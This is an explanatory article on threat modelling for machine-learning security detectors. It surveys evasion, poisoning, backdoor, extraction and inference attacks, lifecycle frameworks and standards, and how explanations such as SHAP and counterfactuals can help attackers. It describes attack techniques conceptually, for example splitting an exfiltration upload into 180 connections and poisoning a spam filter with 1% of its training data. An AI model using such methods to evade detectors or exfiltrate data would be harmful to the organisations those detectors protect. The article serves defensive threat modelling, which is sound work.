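# Threat modelling across the machine-learning lifecycle in cybersecurity, including the risks that explanations create

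## Machine-learning detectors, attacks on them, and explanations of their verdicts

Threat modelling means writing down what a system's owners want to protect and from whom, what an attacker knows and can do, and where an attack can enter. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software, but machine learning adds further threats. An attacker can supply training data that teaches the system bad rules, and the system's outputs can reveal information about the model and its training data.

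The cybersecurity tools considered here, such as malware scanners, spam filters and intrusion detection systems, are each built around a detector, a machine-learning model that classifies files, network traffic or events as malicious or benign. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) points out that most research on fooling classifiers has dealt with images, a field with few real adversaries. Cybersecurity has many, including ransomware developers, who collect no ransom unless their programs get past anti-malware products.

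A detector's lifecycle runs from data collection through feature extraction, training and deployment to monitoring and retraining, and lifecycle frameworks list the threats at each stage. Many detectors also output explanations of their verdicts. Analysts want these explanations, but attackers can use or falsify them, so a threat model may have to cover them too.

### One network flow, from sensor to retraining

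Suppose that at 03:12 a laptop in a company's accounts office uploads 900 megabytes to an outside server through port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. In the collection stage, a network sensor records the connection as a flow, a short summary with the two addresses, the ports, the times and the amount of data sent each way.

To build the detector that will classify this flow, the security team gathered a large store of old flows months earlier and labelled each one malicious or benign. Some labels came from analysts who had investigated an incident, and others from test networks on which the team staged attacks. For files, the labels often come from outside the organisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how attackers can submit files of their choice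 to threat intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other external methods, rather than the attackers, determine the labels.

The next step is feature extraction, in which a program turns each flow into a fixed list of numbers, here the volume sent out, the hour and the destination port. Real detectors use far more than three features. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The team then deploys the model, which takes the numbers for a new flow and returns a score between 0 and 1. In this example, the team has set the alarm threshold at 0.50, and the night-time upload scores 0.76.

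An analyst now has an alert to review. The upload may have been a backup job that somebody forgot to register, or someone may have been stealing the accounts. Either way, the analyst's finding becomes a new label, and the flow joins the training data at the next retraining.

Retraining keeps a detector up to date but also gives attackers a chance to corrupt what it learns. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because its signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it misses the real attack later.

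### Six attacks on a detector

Evasion means changing a malicious input, such as a file or network traffic, so that a trained detector passes it as benign, without altering the detector itself. The changes need not be sophisticated. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, which relied on simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

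Poisoning corrupts training data to degrade the model. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. They sent spam filled with words that occur in legitimate mail, so the filter came to associate those words with spam and blocked the legitimate mail too. Outside the laboratory, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal service then misclassified the family.

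A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The model behaves normally unless an input contains a hidden trigger, in which case it gives the verdict the attacker wants. One such attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, planted a backdoor in Android malware classifiers using triggers built from pieces of benign code.

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's outputs to build a copy of it, called a surrogate model. Researchers trained a surrogate of the email protection system sold by the security company Proofpoint, studied it, and used what they learned to evade the real product. A surrogate rarely matches the original exactly, but it does not need to, because an input that fools one model often fools another trained for the same task.

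The two remaining attacks target the training data. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in that data. A common method relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on the examples it trains on. If the error on a record falls below a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. A malware author could use this to learn whether a security vendor already has a sample of a tool the author believes is secret.

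Model inversion uses a model to reconstruct the typical content of its training data. It usually produces a representative example of a class rather than an actual record. An attack on an intrusion detector trained on one company's traffic could produce a profile of a normal day on that network, including its working hours and its usual ports and traffic volumes.

### The parts of a threat model

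A threat model for a detector begins with the assets, the things whose loss would cause harm. In the accounts-office example, these include the accounts, the model, the stored traffic and the analysts' time. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) define a security goal as a requirement whose violation compromises an asset. Security engineers usually group such goals under confidentiality, integrity and availability.

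For a detector, integrity means keeping attackers away from what it guards. It typically fails through false negatives, which are malicious inputs that the detector misses. False positives are the main threat to availability. Barreno and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a merchant who wants a competitor's sales traffic blocked as an intrusion. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) adds that repeated false alarms can strain the whole system, and that an automatic response to a single one may delete harmless data. Confidentiality covers the model and its training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on confidentiality under the term "privacy".

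*Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, divides the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. There are many gray-box cases in between. In the usual one, the attacker knows the features and the type of model but has to gather substitute data. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they are used to show how much damage an attack could do.

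Black-box attackers usually know something about the system they are attacking. Biggio and Roli note that anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and needs some idea of what it examines. If the detector monitors how a program behaves when it runs, adding code that never executes will not help the attacker evade detection.

Capability, which is separate from knowledge, covers whether the attacker can insert training examples (and what fraction of the total), choose their labels, alter the training software, or query the deployed model without limit. Where these abilities are uncertain, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker. The last part, the entry point, is where in the pipeline the attack happens, which can be the sensor, the data store, the processing code, the model or its output.

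The six attacks differ on most of these points. The table follows the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues, who treat model inversion as a form of data reconstruction.

| Attack | Entry point | Goal violated | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Input to the deployed detector | Integrity | Control of the malicious file or traffic |
| Poisoning | Training or retraining data | Availability or integrity | Control of some training examples |
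| Backdoor | Training data, then a deployed input | Integrity | Control of examples at both stages, or of the training code |
| Model extraction | Queries to the deployed detector | Confidentiality | Query access |
| Membership inference | Queries to the deployed detector | Confidentiality | Query access and the record in question |
| Model inversion | Queries to the deployed detector | Confidentiality | Query access |

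A threat model for the accounts office might therefore include an outsider who has black-box knowledge of the deployed detector, can shape the traffic of one infected laptop but not the training data, and tries to send the accounts out without triggering an alert.

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message has a drawback for the spammer, such as weakening the sales pitch, and the spammer gives up when the drawbacks outweigh the benefit of getting through. They assumed that each side knew the other's position completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it. Barreno and colleagues published a general classification in 2006 and extended it in 2010.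 They classified attacks by whether they alter training or only exploit the finished model, whether they aim at integrity or availability, and whether they target one input or many. In their 2018 synthesis, Biggio and Roli added privacy violations and a fuller account of the attacker's knowledge. They also dated the start of the field to 2004, disputing the widespread belief that it began in 2014, when researchers found that tiny changes to images could fool deep neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion work to 1988. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also begin their history with spam filters, and they arrange two decades of attacks by lifecycle stage.

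### Why a changed program must still run

A detector never handles a program or a connection directly. It works on the numbers that feature extraction produced. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the world of real files and traffic the problem space and the world of numbers the feature space. A feature mapping φ leads from one to the other, so that an object z has the feature vector

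φ(z) = x

In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the detector classify x + δ as benign, within limits on which features may change and by how much. With a white-box model, this is often a routine optimisation problem. But the attacker also needs a real object z′ whose features are at or near x + δ, and φ generally cannot be inverted to find one.

Different objects can share the same features. Barreno and colleagues give an example from spam. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" is a sales pitch, and "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" is closer to a warning, but a filter that only checks which words occur can't distinguish them. The opposite problem, that some feature vectors correspond to no working object, matters more to attackers. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a paper on Android malware, observes that feature-space attacks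 are easier to run because they only change numbers, but that the program described by the resulting vector may not work.

Small edits can break a program, whereas an attacker can alter any pixel of an image and still have a picture. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a program that calls WriteFile, the Windows function for writing to a file. Replacing that call with ReadFile changes what the program does, and changing an arbitrary byte of an instruction may crash it. Network packets must also keep a valid structure.

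The upload from the accounts office shows the same problem in traffic. An attacker who wants to reduce the recorded size per connection from 900 megabytes to 5 megabytes still has to send all the data. They must therefore split it into 180 connections, which increases any feature that counts connections. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted by-products side-effect features.

They also set out four conditions for a realistic attack in problem space:

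1. The attacker must be able to make the changes with the means available.
2. The changed object must keep its function, which for malware means its malicious behaviour. Since no general procedure can prove that two programs are equivalent, researchers check this with tests.
3. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The changes must survive preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code or permissions.

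Several earlier malware attacks failed to meet at least one of these four conditions. One attack added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions, but a simple check for unused permissions would have removed them. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, adopts the four conditions as its criteria.

Meeting the conditions is difficult but possible. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from benign Android apps into malicious ones and tested the results on a dataset of about 170,000 apps. The modified apps evaded both DREBIN, a well-known Android malware classifier, and a version hardened against evasion, and each took a few minutes on average to produce. An attack shown only in feature space is weaker evidence of a threat than one demonstrated with running malware, so it matters for a threat model which kind a paper reports.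 Pierazzi and colleagues counted more than 1,600 papers on attacking machine learning over six years and found that only about 40 concerned malware, many of which tested attacks only in feature space.

### Four ways to explain a verdict

An analyst who sees a score of 0.76 knows that something may be wrong with the upload, but not what. Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, argue that analysts need to understand the basis of a recommendation before they investigate further. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, found that 58% of the studies they classified aimed to support people who use a model's output. Model designers also use explanations, often to discover that a detector relies on a quirk of its training data.

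Some models, such as small decision trees, need little explaining because a person can read them in full. Nadeem and colleagues call these models white-box, meaning that people can understand them. The term is unrelated to a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model under attack. Neural networks and large ensembles of trees need a separate explanation method, applied after training. A local explanation covers one verdict, and a global one covers the model's overall behaviour. The four methods below are mostly used for local explanations, and the first three produce a feature attribution, a score for each feature's contribution to the verdict.

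**SHAP.** The name is short for Shapley additive explanations, after a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP divides a model's output among its features:

f(x) = base value + sum of feature contributions

Here f(x) is the detector's score for the input x, and the base value is its average score over a reference set, such as a sample of ordinary flows. For the upload, with invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

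| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base value | 0.10 |
| Upload size: 900 megabytes | +0.48 |
| Time: 03:12 | +0.24 |
| Destination port: 443 | −0.06 |
| Detector's score | 0.76 |

The common port lowers the score slightly, and the other two features push it over the threshold. The 0.48 for upload size is calculated by filling in the flow's features one at a time while the rest vary as they do in the reference set. If the upload size is filled in first, the average score rises from 0.10 to 0.46, a gain of 0.36. If the hour is already filled in, the upload size raises the average from 0.22 to 0.82, a gain of 0.60, because this detector treats a large upload at night as much more suspicious than either fact alone. The port does not affect these gains. The upload size comes before the hour in three of the six possible orders and after it in the other three, so its contribution is the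 average of 0.36 and 0.60, or 0.48.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of features, so practical versions of SHAP use sampling or exploit the model's structure. The result also depends on the reference set. If the upload is compared with other night-time backups instead of ordinary office traffic, the base value and every contribution may change even though the detector has not. The contributions explain the score even when it is wrong, so the table would be the same if the upload really was a backup.

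Security researchers used additive scores long before SHAP. In the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues studied, the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam equals a constant plus one term per feature. They assume a spammer who knows every term and picks the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the spam threshold.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the detector's score for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. For the upload, LIME might vary the size, hour and port and find that the score for similar uploads depends mostly on size. LIME needs only the detector's outputs, so it works with any kind of model. However, the explanation can change depending on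 how LIME samples the copies, and a linear fit can miss sharp thresholds.

**Gradient-based maps** show how fast a neural network's score changes as each input value changes. The method computes these rates, sometimes processes them further, and displays them as a heat map over the pixels of an image or the bytes of a file. It takes one backward pass through the network rather than thousands of queries, but it requires access to the model's internals and usable gradients, which rules out ordinary decision trees. A plain gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it may be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal if the score has already levelled off.

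A counterfactual shows a similar input that would have received a different verdict. For the upload, it might be the same connection at the same hour and through the same port, but with 60 megabytes instead of 900 and a score of 0.41. Many people find this easier to understand than a list of contributions. An input usually has more than one counterfactual. Moving the upload to mid-morning, for example, might also have brought the score below 0.50. The method's definition of "similar" determines which one the analyst sees. Because a counterfactual is a point in feature space, it may describe a flow or a program that nobody could produce.

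## Choosing a framework that covers the whole lifecycle

A team modelling the threats to a detector can start from a published framework. Several surveys sort attacks by lifecycle stage, and a team that works through the stages in order is less likely to overlook an attack. However, the surveys disagree about what the stages are, and an attack that fits none of the chosen survey's stages is easy to miss.

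Three recent surveys show how much frameworks differ. *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) covers only malware detectors. Tekeste and colleagues cover machine learning in general and add governance. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Computer Vision*) brings three families of attack under one mathematical definition.

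| Lifecycle stage | He and colleagues | Tekeste and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Building the dataset | Data collection and preparation | Pre-training |
| Feature extraction | Extracting features | No separate stage | No separate stage |
| Training | Creating the model | Model training | Training |
| Between training and deployment | No separate stage | Testing and evaluation | Post-training |
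| Deployment | Deploying the model | Deployment and monitoring | Deployment, then inference |
| Monitoring | Part of deployment | Part of deployment | No separate stage |
| Retraining | Part of deployment | Part of data collection | No separate stage |

Feature extraction matters a great deal in security tools because attackers often target it. A malware author can encrypt the text strings in a program, or "pack" the program by compressing or encrypting its code until it runs. The extractor then misses the features that would identify the program as malicious. He and colleagues cite a test of ten commercial antivirus products in which malware easily escaped detection after trivial changes. A general framework has no obvious place for this kind of attack.

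Retraining has the weakest coverage in the table because none of the three surveys treats it as a separate stage. A modeller should add that stage for a detector that learns from last month's traffic.

### A grid of risks for malware detectors

He et al. describe a malware detector as a file dataset, a feature extractor and a model, with the detection result as output. Their four stages follow the order in which a developer builds and uses these parts. In Stage 1, the developer gathers files from sources such as VirusTotal or Google Play and chooses how many benign and malicious ones to keep. In Stage 2, the developer turns the files into features by inspecting the code or running it, and in Stage 3 trains the model. In Stage 4, the detector runs on users' devices or on a server, the developer monitors its performance, and newly confirmed malware goes back into the file database.

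They then cross the components with the three security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

| Component | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data leak | Poisoned samples enter | Corruption keeps recent malware out |
| Feature extractor | The extraction method leaks | Obfuscation hides malicious features | Malware blocks the analysis |
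| Model | Architecture or parameters leak | An attacker alters the model, for example by flipping bits in memory | Nothing beyond ordinary attacks such as flooding a server |
| Detection result | No risk listed | Too many false negatives | Too many false positives |

This framework is attractive mainly because a threat modeller can go through the grid cell by cell and write down either a plausible attacker or a reason for leaving the cell empty. It also makes gaps visible to a reviewer.

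He and colleagues leave the cell for confidentiality risks to detection results empty because a malware scanner usually shares its results with its user. Yet they also explain that sharing results exposes the model to extraction, so a result that isn't secret can still reveal information about something that is. Not every detector shares its results, either. In the accounts-office example, the alert goes to an analyst, and an intruder on the laptop would want to know whether the upload triggered one. For a network detector, the cell should therefore list a confidentiality risk, and an explanation of the verdict would belong in the same cell.

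Confidentiality also gets little attention in research. Of the 59 representative works that He and colleagues classify (33 attacks and 26 defences), only one targets confidentiality, a 2023 attack by Rigaki and Garcia that copied the behaviour of commercial antivirus engines. Most of the others concern integrity, usually malware that passes as benign. He and colleagues found no defence in the malware field that protects the model's confidentiality.

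These counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, not what attackers want. Well-labelled malware datasets are rare and expensive, and companies usually keep them private, so a leak could do real damage. But current extraction attacks on malware detectors need many queries and often assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture. A modeller who finds little evidence for a confidentiality threat should record the risk as uncertain rather than low.

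The framework is also limited to malware. He and colleagues found no Stage 3 attacks specific to malware detectors, although they note that someone could slip malicious code into an open-source training library or tamper with rented hardware. None of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated in the real world.

### The earliest-stage rule

Many attacks affect several stages, so a stage-based framework needs a rule for where to put them. He and colleagues assign each attack to the earliest stage at which it influences the system, because developers prefer to remove a risk where it enters. Poisoning, for example, does its damage after deployment but starts in the dataset, so it is a Stage 1 attack.

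The rule also prevents double counting. Wu and colleagues place backdoor attacks at pre-training, training and inference. Tekeste and colleagues list planting a backdoor separately from activating it. They also split evasion, placing attacks with full knowledge of the model in the testing stage and black-box attacks in deployment. This split is reasonable because a tester and an outsider work under different conditions. But two teams, each using one of these schemes, would count different numbers of threats for the same detector.

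A defence is not always available at the earliest stage. He et al. found no defence against poisoning that works during dataset construction. Existing defences belong to Stages 3 and 4, and most come from other fields. One group tested ten of these borrowed defences against a malware backdoor, with unsatisfactory results. A threat model should therefore record both where an attack enters and where the team could still defend against it.

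Retraining makes the earliest-stage rule ambiguous. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss detectors that learn continuously from the traffic they monitor. If malicious traffic evades such a detector, the detector learns to treat it as legitimate, and similar attacks become harder to detect. Rosenberg and colleagues classify this as an attack on the deployed model because the poisoning is usually a by-product. The earliest-stage rule gives the same answer for the first round. By the second round, however, the training data is already contaminated, so a team whose detector retrains automatically should enter the threat under both the deployed model and the training data.

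The rule can also hide how an attacker prepared. Suppose someone reads a deployed detector's explanations and uses them to design poisoned samples for the next retraining. Reading an explanation changes nothing in the system, so the rule places the attack at data collection and leaves out the leak that made it possible. Adding a column for the attacker's source of information solves this.

### Testing whether two attacks reinforce each other

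Attacks at different stages can interact. In research on image classifiers, poisoning and evasion have strengthened each other. He and colleagues tested whether the same is true for Android malware.

The experiment used 149,534 apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malicious. The poisoning attack, the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor, added about 100 poisoned samples. The evasion attack, AdvDroidZero, needs no knowledge of the detector and was allowed ten queries per malware sample. It was run on 100 samples that both a poisoned and a clean model had detected, and the comparison was repeated for seven malware families and three kinds of trigger.

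The poisoned model was easier to evade than the clean one for five of the seven families when the trigger could use any feature, and for four when the trigger was limited to features that an attacker can change in a working app. When the trigger used only features that no attacker could change in practice, the poisoned model was easier to evade for three families and harder for three others. Some of the differences were large. With triggers limited to features an attacker can change, the attack succeeded for the leadbolt family 47% of the time against the poisoned model and 31% against the clean one. For eldorado, it succeeded 18% of the time against the poisoned model and 32% against the clean one.

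He and colleagues conclude that poisoned malware-detection models are not necessarily easier to evade. They suspect that an evasion attack rarely produces the exact combination of features that forms the trigger, because most app features are either present or absent and the changed app must still work.

This conclusion is sound within limits, but the data are noisy. The success rate against the clean models alone ranged from 20% to 36% across the comparisons, so a gap of a few percentage points means little. The poisoned model was also easier to attack in 12 of the 21 comparisons. He and colleagues also split their dataset at random, a practice they criticise elsewhere in the survey because a real detector trains on older malware and has to detect newer malware. The experiment is a reason not to assume that two attacks together are always worse than either alone, but it does not justify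 leaving the combination out of a threat model.

Their other experiment concerned two activities within Stage 4. Detectors lose accuracy as malware changes over time, a problem called concept drift, and some tools flag inputs that no longer resemble the training data. He et al. tried one of these tools, TRANSCENDENT, on malware that AdvDroidZero had altered, and its best version caught nearly all of the altered malware. But new software also looks unfamiliar, so false alarms are likely to increase as the detector ages.

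### One formula for three kinds of attack

Wu and colleagues start from a definition rather than a type of product. Their five stages cover three families of attack: backdoors, adversarial examples (inputs changed to evade the model) and weight attacks. The first two also appear in the other surveys. In weight attacks, which are less familiar, the attacker changes the parameters of a finished model, either by editing them or by flipping bits in the memory of the device that runs it.

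In the 2023 preprint of the survey, they write all three as one problem. The attacker looks for a changed input x′ and changed parameters w′ that minimise

S(x, x′; w, w′) + C(x, y; w, w′) + I(x′, y′; w, w′)

Here x is the original input, w the original parameters, y the correct label and y′ the label the attacker wants. S is small when the changes are hard to notice, C is small when ordinary inputs still get the right label, and I is small when the changed input gets the attacker's label. In an evasion attack, the parameters stay the same (w′ = w) and the attacker searches only for a changed input x′. A weight attack changes w. A backdoor changes the parameters through poisoned training and the input through a trigger.

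The formula helps check whether a threat model is complete. If the threat model covers changes to inputs but not to parameters, the modeller should ask who can write to the file or memory that holds the machine-learning model. This matters most when a detector runs on customers' devices or uses a pre-trained network from another company.

The formula has two weaknesses for security tools. First, the preprint concentrates on image classification, where a small change is one that people cannot see. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that "small" has no clear meaning for a program. Replacing WriteFile with ReadFile changes the operation but not the medium, while replacing it with RegSetValueEx still writes data, but to the Windows registry instead of a file. Second, model extraction and membership inference don't fit the formula, because an attacker who copies a model or identifies its training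 data doesn't cause a wrong prediction.

A companion survey, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), also arranges defences by lifecycle stage, so a threat modeller can look up a threat and its possible controls under the same stage. The project page for the two surveys lists defences such as detecting poisoned data before training, using fingerprints to reveal whether someone has altered a deployed model, and detecting suspicious sequences of queries.

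Wu and colleagues conclude that isolated defences are not enough against attacks coordinated across several stages. This is reasonable advice for planning, but the malware experiment shows that a team still has to test whether a combination of defences works on its own detector.

### Governance and the published standards

Tekeste and colleagues, who last searched the literature in March 2026, add governance to confidentiality, integrity and availability. They use "governance failure" to mean a breach of policy, such as a user getting around the limits an organisation has set on a model. For a detector, a comparable case might be an analyst who switches off alerts for a department without approval.

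They also give testing, which is easy to overlook, its own stage. Tests show defenders where a model is weak, but attackers can use the same tests to refine their methods. If a team stores its evaluation results, including every sample that got past the model, attackers have a reason to steal them.

Tekeste and colleagues recommend combining the lifecycle, which shows where to intervene, with the security goals, which show what to protect. They find integrity failures in all four of their lifecycle stages, but confidentiality risks mainly in training and deployment. The grid by He and colleagues presents much the same idea in a form that a team can fill in.

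For an organisation that must answer to auditors, the most useful part of the survey is its guide to the standards:

- **MITRE ATLAS** is a catalogue of more than 50 tactics and techniques against AI systems, from reconnaissance to the theft of data. It extends ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams already use for ordinary intrusions. ATLAS describes attacks but does not prescribe what to do about them.
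- **The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10** is a short checklist for developers, with entries such as input manipulation, data poisoning and model theft. It concentrates on the application and says less about the rest of the lifecycle.
- **The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary and organises the work under four functions: map, measure, manage and govern. It is a separate document from the NIST taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues.
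- **ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001** are international standards, the former for managing AI risks and the latter for the management system around them. Companies can obtain certification under 42001.
- **The EU AI Act** is law. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document their robustness and resistance to attack, so a team has to establish whether its detector counts as high-risk.

Tekeste and colleagues suggest using ATLAS to identify threats, OWASP for technical countermeasures, and the NIST or ISO documents to manage the remaining risks.

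The survey is less helpful on security tools. Its five case studies cover vehicles, medicine, finance, language systems and connected devices, and Tekeste and colleagues acknowledge that research on images and language largely shaped their taxonomy.

Patel and colleagues used ATLAS to sort attacks by phase of machine-learning operations, or MLOps, the practice of building, releasing and updating models through a largely automated pipeline. Their approach includes parts of the system that a model-centred survey can miss, such as the repository that stores finished models. Tekeste and colleagues object that the work mostly covers traditional predictive models and engineering controls, and that it omits legal duties and the resources needed to run defences. The focus on traditional models hardly matters here, because most detectors are models of that kind, but the omission of running resources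 does matter to a team that has to scan every connection as it happens.

### Describing an attack and rating its risk

Rosenberg and colleagues published their taxonomy before these lifecycle surveys. It recognises only two phases of a model's life, training and inference, but it describes individual attacks in more detail. A modeller records seven characteristics in roughly the order in which an attack unfolds:

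1. what the attacker knows about the detector
2. whether the attacker can read, add to or modify the training set
3. the attacker's goal
4. the phase that the attack targets
5. whether the attack aims at any error, a particular label, or only inputs that carry a trigger
6. which features the attack changes
7. whether the attack produces a working file or connection, or only a list of numbers

The knowledge levels are stricter than in many other taxonomies. An attacker who sees only the detector's label is black-box, but one who also sees its confidence score is gray-box, so an attacker who can read an explanation should count as at least gray-box, even with no other inside information. Rosenberg and colleagues also add a "transparent-box" attacker, who knows the defences as well as the model. They treat a limited number of queries as a separate condition, since cloud services may charge for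 each query and may block a customer who sends too many.

For each published attack in their survey, Rosenberg and colleagues also check whether the attacker's knowledge is realistic, whether the attack produces a working sample, whether it succeeds more than 90% of the time, and whether the dataset and features resemble those in real use. An attack that fails most of these checks can stay in a threat model, but it should not rank near the top.

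None of this yields a ranking. FRAME, a risk-assessment method that Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai published in 2025, is meant to produce one. It rates attacks based on the environment in which the system runs, the characteristics of each attack technique, and the results of earlier research. The rating includes a feasibility score, and a language model adapts the assessment to the system. FRAME is meant for system owners who know their system well but not the research on attacks.

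The same attack can deserve very different ratings in different contexts. A white-box evasion attack is a minor concern for a detector on a locked-down server, but a serious one for a detector inside a product that anyone can buy and take apart. When ratings draw on earlier research, a low score may reflect a lack of experiments rather than a low risk, as with confidentiality attacks on malware detectors, which hardly anyone has tested. It helps to record how much evidence supports each score.

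### Stages, assets and STRIDE

Lifecycle frameworks are one of several ways to organise a threat model. Another is an asset-based model, in which the team lists what it wants to protect and then looks for ways to harm each item. This keeps the team's attention on consequences. In the accounts office, the team would list the accounts first, then include the detector because it protects them. But a team can only protect the assets it thinks of, and few people would think of a feature extractor unless they were working through lifecycle stages or a list of components.

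STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers developed for ordinary software, starts from six types of threat. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team draws a diagram of the system's processes, data stores and connections, then checks each part against these types.

STRIDE works well for the software around a detector. It would prompt a team to ask whether an intruder could log in as an analyst (spoofing), or whether an analyst could relabel an alert and later deny it (repudiation). A team working from a list of attacks on models would be less likely to ask either question. STRIDE also covers poisoning, as tampering with a data store.

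Evasion fits poorly into the category of tampering. An intruder who splits one large upload into 180 small ones sends valid traffic over a permitted port and alters nothing that belongs to the defenders. A modeller can call this tampering with the input, but that label suggests the wrong remedies, such as access controls and checksums. Model extraction is also an awkward fit for its category. It counts as information disclosure, but the attacker may have every right to make each query, and the disclosure comes only from thousands of queries combined.

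The approaches therefore work best together. The lifecycle stages structure the threat model, the assets determine how much each threat matters, and a STRIDE check covers the surrounding software.

### How the frameworks treat explanations

A framework can treat a detector's explanations as an asset to protect, as an entry point for attacks, or as part of the defence. Three of the surveys can be compared on this point:

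| Survey | Asset | Entry point | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | No | No | Briefly, as a way to understand drift |
| Tekeste and colleagues (running text) | No | No | Only in passing, as dashboards that make models more transparent |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

He and colleagues come closest to treating explanations as a threat. They describe attackers who use SHAP to choose the features for a backdoor trigger, or to find the features most worth changing in a piece of malware. In these cases, the attackers have full knowledge of the model and calculate the SHAP values themselves, so withholding the detector's own explanations would not stop them. He and colleagues also mention CADE, a defensive tool that shows which features make a new sample look unfamiliar.

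Tekeste and colleagues list explainability among the topics that qualified a paper for their survey and interpretability among the goals for future research, but their discussion of attacks has no entry on either. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of attacks on interpretability and chose to leave them out, so the omission is not evidence that such attacks are unimportant.

NIST, MITRE and OWASP revise their documents from time to time, so a team that relies on one of them should search the current edition for "explanation", "interpretability", "attribution" and "saliency", and note the edition and the result. The team should read each match in context, because a sentence that praises explainability as a quality of trustworthy AI doesn't count as a threat entry.

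A team can fill this gap in any framework by adding a row for explanations to the grid. The confidentiality cell would cover what explanations reveal about the model or its data, the integrity cell would cover false or misleading explanations, and the availability cell would cover their loss or delay during an incident.

### A rule for choosing

The type of detector should determine the list of stages, and the purpose of the threat model should determine what to add to it.

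| System or purpose | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detector | He and colleagues' stages and grid | A separate retraining stage |
| Network intrusion detector | The same grid, with flows in place of files | Retraining, and the secrecy of alerts |
| Neural network from an outside supplier, or on devices that others control | Wu and colleagues' five stages | Feature extraction and the confidentiality attacks |
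| Audit or legal compliance | Tekeste and colleagues' stages and guide to standards | The grid for the specific type of detector |
| Exercise in which a team plays the attacker | MITRE ATLAS | Rosenberg and colleagues' seven characteristics |
| Deciding what to fix first | A finished list of threats, rated with a method such as FRAME | A note on the strength of the evidence |

If two rows apply, the one that describes the system takes priority. Even if an intrusion detector faces an audit, its threat model still needs to cover feature extraction, and the team can map the finished entries to a standard afterwards. Starting with the standard risks producing a document that satisfies the auditor but omits an intruder who splits an upload into 180 pieces.

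## Why explanations belong in the threat model, and who can obtain them

Explanations belong in a threat model only if they change what an attacker can do. They do so because an explanation carries information beyond the verdict, and some attackers can obtain or influence explanations. The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge, "black-box" and "white-box", do not record whether a particular attacker can do either. A threat model that omits explanations therefore misdescribes attackers, usually as weaker than they really are.

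An intruder who learns only that the night-time upload from the accounts office triggered an alert has to guess what to change next time. One who also sees the SHAP table knows to send less data at once or to wait until morning. The counterfactual even gives an upload size that would have passed at the same hour.

Explanations do not always help an attacker this much. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, identify its training data or reconstruct private records. It found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. The risk depended on what the explanation showed, how the attacker got it, and what the attacker wanted and already knew.

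Attackers also need access to the explanations. Nadeem and colleagues treat attackers as a third audience for explanations, alongside a detector's users and designers. Users and attackers read explanations in much the same way but with opposite aims, and in some security papers, both analysts and attackers have access to the explanations. In their scheme, the attacker can be a person or malware, and may use explanations to poison the model during training, or to evade it or extract information from it after deployment.

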